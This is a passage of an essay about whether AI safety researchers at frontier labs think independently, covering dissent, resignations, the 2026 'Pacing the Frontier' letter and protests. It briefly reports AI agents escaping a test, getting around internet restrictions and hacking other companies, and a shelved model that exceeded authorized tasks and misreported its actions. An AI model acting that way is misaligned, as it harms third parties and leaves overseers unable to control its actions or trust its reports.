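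Other readers defended what safety researchers had achieved at the labs. One expected much of Ngo's audience to think it good that Anthropic exists. This reader granted that Anthropic had sped up AI, but said it had also done more good alignment research than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place. The reader added that a leading company now worried about an AI takeover and would probably support efforts to pause. Ngo partly agrees. He praises Anthropic's early research on the inner workings of models and credits it for not releasing its chatbot before ChatGPT came out.

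The head of one of Anthropic's alignment teams also replied. He described himself as a central example of the people Ngo would want to persuade, disagreed with him about what good science looks like, and listed further analysis that would help him decide whether to change what he worked on. He and Ngo then argued about whether things had gone well so far because of safety work or luck. Neither conceded, though the Anthropic researcher restated Ngo's view to check that he had understood it. The exchange shows that someone at a lab was willing to discuss in public, under criticism, what might make him stop his current work, though one polite exchange is weak evidence about the company.

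Several replies concerned what Ngo was comparing the past with. Alignment researchers clearly helped to build chatbots, but nobody knows how soon chatbots would have arrived without them, or how much less anyone would now know about making them safe. One reader's simple alternative to Ngo's explanation was that making AI more capable may be much easier than making it safe, especially while the systems are weak, and that telling the world AI will be enormously powerful is bound to make somebody race to build it. If so, people with excellent judgment and no vanity might have got much the same result.

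This is a good objection to inferring bad judgment from a bad outcome, but it doesn't apply to evidence about how people reasoned at the time, such as Ngo's downvote or the overhang arguments. He would have a stronger case with more of that evidence, and he has asked other influential people in the field to write retrospectives. He gives Christiano some credit for writing one about his work on training models with human feedback, but finds it defensive.

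### Whether people can resist

A researcher from a small alignment group in Prague thought that Ngo was asking for something most people can't keep up. In early 2023 his group had discussed several ideas for getting more out of language models, including giving them space to write out their thinking. The ideas looked like an easy way to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and carried on with theoretical work. It got almost no credit for this restraint, and for the next couple of years it had trouble keeping staff and finding money. (Its funding has since improved.)

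He also saw a problem with Ngo's examples of integrity. The best known is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it, but somebody with even better judgment might never have joined, and nobody would have heard of them. The same is partly true of Ngo, who accepted the point and said that readers should be more sceptical of him because he was recommending sacrifice with OpenAI's money and prestige behind him.

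Another commenter, impatient with all this, said he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but he wanted not to die much more than he wanted a few million dollars. The researcher from Prague believed him, but didn't think most people work that way. He thought people's beliefs shift until the attractive job seems harmless or even helpful, so hardly anybody decides to help destroy the world for a salary. Clever people, in his view, only produce cleverer justifications. He also thought that when fear of extinction does win, it often does so by suppressing everything else a person wants, which he considered unhealthy and a poor state of mind for original research. Ngo agreed with most of these claims. He said he was writing mainly for people who were close to being able to resist, and for those who could resist only by doing themselves serious psychological harm.

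If beliefs are this easy to bend, fixed rules might protect people better than case-by-case estimates of their impact. Someone who has sworn never to speed up AI can't be talked into an exception. One commenter objected that people can rationalize rules too, by finding loopholes or choosing convenient principles, and that people who all prize integrity will often disagree about what it forbids. Another answered that rules are at least harder to change unnoticed, because dropping a rule that a community has agreed on attracts attention. Estimates of impact change with the news anyway, so a self-serving revision is hard to spot.

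Ngo proposes that people publicly state what their decisions depend on, and then either stick to it or announce that they have changed their minds. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, did something close to this in November 2025, when he published his reasons for moving to Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. He wrote that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that he didn't think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for making it safe, but he took the job because he thought he could do good there.

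A critic could say that Carlsmith fits the pattern Ngo describes, in which an intelligent person decides that the best response to a dangerous company is to work there. But Carlsmith plainly hadn't talked himself into thinking the company was safe. His statement also lets other people ask him what changed if he says in 2029 that the danger was always small.

### Where the talent works

How many people face such pressure depends on how many of the field's best researchers the companies employ. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in 2026 that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier labs. He made the claim in passing, in a comment under his essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, and gave no list, survey or method for measuring talent. The claim is best treated as the impression of someone who has long known the field.

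In 2025, McAleese counted 85 full-time equivalents in technical safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, out of about 600 in the field. If the impression that those 85 hold more than half of the talent is right, they must be, on average, at least six times as talented as researchers elsewhere. If McAleese missed half of the labs' safety staff, the ratio falls to about three. Either ratio is possible in a field where a few people have most of the ideas and the labs pay several times what anybody else can. But people also tend to judge researchers' talent by whether a lab has hired them, which would make the claim partly circular.

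Habryka thought that the field's general sense of how hard alignment is, and of whether the world is on track, comes largely from people whose employers have a strong interest in the answer. He worried about this influence, which a headcount would not measure. He suspected that the world might be better off if several older disciplines each worked on the problem in their own way, instead of a single field of AI safety. They would probably think less clearly about it, but nobody could capture all of them at once.

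Habryka's essay makes this argument through short tales. In one, a brilliant scientist founds a field, which then attracts people who want careers. They publish flashy results on easy problems close to the hard ones she cared about. She dislikes conflict and doesn't think it is her job to stop them, and after twenty years the original problems remain unsolved. Habryka thinks AI safety and effective altruism are vulnerable to this because they have plenty of money, high turnover of leaders, no formal membership, and a habit of following whoever is most admired at the moment.

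One reader thought Habryka had this backwards, because divided groups are usually easier to take over, as the conquistadors showed when they set the peoples of the Americas against one another. Habryka replied that a loose movement steered by its most prestigious members is too disorganized to defend itself but united enough to be worth capturing. In his view, the field had acquired professional salaries without the bodies that professions use to discipline their members, and he would have preferred more formal institutions, such as membership rules, journals or even courts. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that professionalization has made AI safety too institutional.

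### Selection, pressure and deference

If safety researchers rarely disagree with their lab in public, the lab may have hired agreeable people. Pay, colleagues or a communications department may have made them agreeable after they joined. Or they may have learned to follow people they admired long before they were hired. Ngo's history contains all three. He joined OpenAI partly for prestige, and a company with a lot of prestige to offer will attract people who care about it. He thinks working there then warped people's reasoning further. Outsiders who had never taken OpenAI's money gave it the benefit of the doubt because they trusted Christiano.

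Even a single act, such as the downvote, is hard to assign to one of these causes. Ngo doesn't say whether he was on OpenAI's payroll when he cast it. He remembers fearing for the community's relations with the company, which sounds more like loyalty than worry about his pay.

The three explanations do predict different things:

| Explanation | Before joining a lab | After joining | Similar people who never joined |
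|---|---|---|---|
| The lab selects agreeable people | Already milder than the rest of the field | No change | More critical |
| Pressure after hiring | Typical of the field | Milder than before | More critical |
| Earlier deference | Close to the views of people they admire | Change when those people change their minds | Equally deferential |

If 40 out of 100 safety researchers outside the labs had publicly criticized a lab's decisions, compared with 10 out of 100 inside, the difference would be 30 people. What the insiders wrote before the labs hired them would help separate selection from pressure. If only 12 of them had ever criticized a lab before being hired, selection would explain 28 of the 30 and pressure at most two. If 38 had, selection would explain two and pressure at most 28. Deference wouldn't show up in the difference, because it would lower both numbers. A study that only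 compared insiders with outsiders could find no gap and conclude that everybody was thinking freely, when everybody was following the same few people.

Real records would be harder to interpret, because somebody who hopes to work at a lab may stop criticizing it a year before applying, which makes pressure look like selection. It would help to ask people the same questions anonymously at several points, starting when they are students. If their anonymous answers stay critical while their public statements grow milder, they are probably afraid or discreet. If the anonymous answers grow milder too, their beliefs have changed, as the researcher from Prague expects. They may have changed for good reasons, since people inside a company learn things that outsiders don't know. Comparing new employees with candidates who narrowly missed getting a job would show how much of the change would have happened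 without the job.

Deference is the hardest of the three to detect by asking. *The problem of graceful deference* describes people who oppose genetic engineering because others do, are embarrassed to say so, and make up reasons that they can't defend and may later swap for different ones. It adds that deferring is often right when you haven't studied a question. Because people who defer can still give reasons, a single interview may not reveal their deference. Asking again six months later would reveal more, because invented reasons tend to change while the conclusion stays the same. It would also help to watch what happens when a leading figure reverses his position. If hundreds of people make the same reversal within a month and each claims to have found independent grounds for it, they are probably deferring.

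Some evidence suggests that people defer even when no lab pays them. For example, when Taylor doubted the short forecasts during her years at MIRI, people appealed to Yudkowsky's judgment. Accounts of OpenAI's review process support the idea of pressure after hiring, but they come from very few people. The evidence for selection is mostly Ngo's account of himself, along with his complaint that the community treats donations and veganism as signs that a person can be trusted with power.

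Some people fit none of the three descriptions because they have decided for themselves what matters but work on something else. One participant in these debates thought that many promising researchers would prefer to study how to align systems smarter than people, but were doing work they could tell wouldn't matter, because that was where the jobs were. He had recently met two who had more or less burned out over it. Those two would count as independent thinkers in a survey of beliefs but look like conformists to anyone who saw only their projects.

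## How safety staff acted when they disagreed with their employers

Resigning or protesting in public is better evidence that someone thinks for themselves than saying so in an interview, because it usually means giving something up. The strength of that evidence depends on what the person stood to lose and whether their employer minded.

Jan Leike, who had warned his DeepMind colleagues in 2019 that human-level AI might be near, later moved to OpenAI, where he led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. He said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get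 computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next models.

Leike risked less than most people would have in his place, because any rival would have hired him, and Anthropic did before the end of the month. But he gave up the leadership of what was, on paper, one of the best-equipped safety teams in the world, and his complaint about computing power was specific enough for OpenAI to rebut if it was false. His move to Anthropic also shows that, although he thought OpenAI had the wrong priorities, he was still willing to work for a company that trains frontier models.

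### Shares and silence

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value. Equity vests as employees stay at the company, and once vested, it is normally theirs to keep. But OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose equity that had already vested.

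Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He wanted to be free to say what he thought, so he refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticizing the company. Refusing put at risk equity that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In May, after journalists published the terms, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the condition and released former staff from their promises not to criticize it, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

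He couldn't have known it would end that way, so the right measure of his commitment is the money he expected to lose. The episode also changes how to interpret the lack of criticism from other former OpenAI staff. Some of them had signed a contract to keep quiet, so their silence was almost no evidence that they were mostly content, although outsiders could have read it that way until May 2024.

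In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about the dangers of AI. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had earlier worked at Anthropic (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

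The request was modest, since the signatories asked for permission to speak, not for any company to build its models more slowly. A 2025 California law has since given them part of what they wanted by protecting employees of frontier labs who report catastrophic risks, though the letter was only one of many influences on that debate.

### Two months short

Equity can also stop people from leaving. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that staff must stay for six months before any equity vests, so he left with none.

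He could have waited. Eight more weeks of one man's work would hardly have changed the fate of the world, and he could have given the money to a safety charity. A career adviser working through the sums might have told him to stay until November. But then he couldn't have told Mills that he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. He bought credibility with the equity, and the price was probably high. (He still holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before, so he hasn't cut his financial ties to the industry completely. Since he criticized both companies, it's hard to see how that would have biased him in Anthropic's favour or against it.)

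Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, rather than on safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He proposed closer coordination between labs and possibly "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He also appealed to researchers still at the labs, asking whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway.

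His post said that neither company was acting responsibly. Yet he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he worried that it would have to. These statements are consistent only if he thinks joining the race is irresponsible however carefully a company does it. That seems to be his view, and it is a judgment about strategy, which outsiders can make about as well as he can. Readers were mistaken if they took his resignation as proof that he had witnessed a particular misdeed.

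X counted more than 115 million views of the post within a day. Two of Anthropic's safety leaders then publicly agreed with him but stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, said that many staff at AI companies desperately wanted to slow down. He explains in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) that he stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

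These three mostly agree about the danger but disagree about where a person can do something about it, so it would be misleading to rank them by courage, with Coxon at the top. If Marks is right about his research, resigning would have drawn more press coverage but left the world worse off.

The risk Hubinger and Marks took is harder to judge. Anthropic itself had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and Joe Carlsmith had written something equally bleak about the company's lack of a plan when he joined in 2025. By September, employees could evidently say such things and still have a good career there. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The same report quotes the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who said that she was shocked but that some of the messaging could be marketing,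 since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he wasn't marketing the company. That evidence doesn't apply to the people who stayed, who presumably have equity of their own, although telling investors that the company may help to end the world seems unlikely to raise its share price.

### A letter the bosses signed

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon had joined a much more popular kind of protest by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of AI companies. It came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories from at least nine companies (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day there were 1,224.

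The signatories wanted the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed for a deliberate, industry-wide slowdown of automated AI development. They left open whether a slowdown should happen, so people with very different opinions could sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a slowdown or an indefinite ban in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing development could do more harm than good, but signed so that any attempt would at least be planned.

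The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough calculation by Andrew Trask of how many people signed at each company:

| Employer | Signatories | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The last row overstates the share of employees who signed, because Google as a whole has far more than 10,219 employees and at least one signatory works in its cloud business. Most of the signatories can't have been safety staff. In 2025 McAleese counted 85 full-time equivalents in technical safety at these three companies. Even if the true number was five times that by the following summer, and all of them had signed, they would make up well under half of the 1,095 signatures.

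The signatures are weak evidence of dissent, because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed and both companies endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed may have been sincere, but signing didn't show that they would act against their employers' wishes. A few people came closer to showing this. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

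Even so, 267 people, or 24% of the list, didn't give their names. Many of them worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, where the endorsement should have made signing safe. They may have been worried about future employers or strangers on the internet. In 2024, when no company had endorsed anything, 6 of the 13 signatories (46%) were anonymous. The drop would make sense if signing had become less risky, but in a group as small as the 2024 one, chance alone could produce a share that high about one time in sixteen.

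The letter is better evidence of urgency. Its signatories included people who worked on making models more capable, and some of them were plainly alarmed. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

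Signing may also have helped with a problem seen in the smoke experiment, where people stayed in their seats because everyone around them looked calm. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thought that coordination becomes possible once people in every lab, and in both China and the United States, can see that the others want to slow down too. A statement that people can sign without risk shows this better than a risky one, because more people will sign it.

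Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too soft. The statement opened by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this wasn't guaranteed. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it, and nobody would say that it might lead to better commutes. Thezvi replied that getting so many important names required softer wording. Both are probably right, since the wording that brought in chief scientists also let them sign without saying that their own work might kill everyone.

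Signing the list didn't indicate what someone would do. Coxon soon quit, Hubinger agreed with him but stayed, and Leike had already left one lab for another. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, also signed.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's department was involved in the decision, a kind of influence that the volunteers of 2005 could only have hoped for. In internal tests, the model misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor had, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

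The Singularity Institute had a stricter rule against risky projects in 2004, but it had no such project to stop. Jain's staff had a finished product with a launch date, and a developer conference was about to begin. Anthropic launched a new model of its own on the day the news came out. Holding back a product at such a time is expensive, and no one had to resign or write an open letter to make it happen.

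Public information doesn't make clear how much of this was the safety staff's doing. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, researchers flagged the behaviour during testing. Jain might have had the power to veto the release, or might have recommended against it to executives who agreed. The executives might also have decided for other reasons and asked the head of safety to explain.

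OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to hold the model back. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was suing the company and had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI had already paused training on its most advanced models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and Altman had spent part of September calling for a slower pace. Another embarrassing incident that autumn would have badly hurt the company. Customers also don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, so a manager who cared only about sales might have made the same decision.

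The safety tests were still relevant, because without them the executives might have learned about the problem from their customers. But the lawyers and the sales department wanted the same outcome as the safety staff, so the case doesn't really show whether a safety veto would hold against their opposition. It would be more convincing if safety staff had stopped a profitable model that customers would have loved, without senators scrutinizing the company.

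A safety team that can block only releases also has no say over internal tests and training. The agents had been escaping during those stages, and OpenAI's worst incidents that summer happened then too, including the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Jain said OpenAI held models to a particularly high standard when they were going to users.

The delay was short, and in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed better than GPT-6 Astra on several tests and cost much less to run. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "high" level of risk for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. It was also rated "critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests.

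This time the danger led to conditions instead of a cancellation. That could be sensible if the new model tells the truth about its actions and stays within its instructions, since GPT-6.1 was cancelled for failing to do so. But in July, hundreds of OpenAI's own staff had asked the government to help pace automated AI research. Within four months they got a model that was better at it, and the company was not violating anything in the letter they had signed.

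### Outside the gates

Some people who share these fears, but had no power to block a release and no equity to give up, have protested outside the companies' offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco on hunger strike for about a month, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet stopped after about two weeks.

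The men on hunger strike in London asked only that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, say publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. He didn't do so during the strike. Less than a year later, Stephanie Chan, a scientist at Google, named him in her comment on "Pacing the Frontier" as one of many leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. The strike may have contributed to this, but models had improved enormously in the meantime and OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies, which probably did more to change minds in the industry.

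Reichstadter had more in common with the heroic volunteers than most salaried researchers do. Nobody assigned him the job, he had no reason to think the company would listen, and he risked his health. Members of Stop AI, a group he helped found, have been arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, is a more conventional campaign. It calls for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models, and its volunteers lobby politicians and hold legal demonstrations. Members can help in their spare time without taking it on themselves to save the world.

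These protesters are still ready to act without permission, but where the Singularity Institute once planned for a small team to build a safe superintelligence, they want governments to make sure that no small group builds one at all. Their approach is much less exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because a misguided hunger strike mainly harms the striker.

If Coxon is right, people inside the labs still follow the old plan. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but don't trust anyone else to be responsible, so they think they have to build the technology themselves, however dangerous that is. In 2005 a few people in a chat room reasoned this way, and now a company with thousands of employees and enormous computing power does. Coxon called it a "hubristic gamble". But he too decided that he couldn't leave the problem to his colleagues, so the same ethic can lead one person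 to leave and another to stay.

Most people in the field do neither. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, wrote in his comment on the July letter that every individual has an impact and a responsibility to make sure AI is developed well. He added that he wasn't speaking for the company.

### Objections that stay in the meeting

Nobody has published a rate of dissent for any AI company, and the public record isn't enough to calculate one. If signing the July letter counts as dissent, the rate at Anthropic was 9.8%, and the signers included the chief executive. If only resigning in protest counts, Coxon's resignation alone makes the rate about one in 5,600. Neither figure is a good measure of how often safety staff object.

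Suppose that in one year 40 of a company's 200 safety staff object to a decision. Managers change course for 25 of them, ten drop the matter, four leave quietly for other jobs, and one resigns publicly. A fifth of the staff objected and most of them got their way, but an outsider sees only the public resignation and concludes that dissent is rare and ends in resignation. With different invented numbers, the outsider could just as easily miss 40 people whose managers ignored them.

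People who resign publicly are also unusual in that they can afford to leave, or think they can, and have usually given up on changing the company from within. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already collected their equity. Somebody with a mortgage and a visa that depends on the job may hold the same opinion but never express it publicly.

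A company could, without exposing anyone, publish how many formal safety objections its staff raised about each major release, how many led to a change, and who had the final say on the rest. Staff would need a way to object without revealing their names to their managers. The "right to warn" signatories asked for this in 2024, along with a route to the company's board and to regulators.
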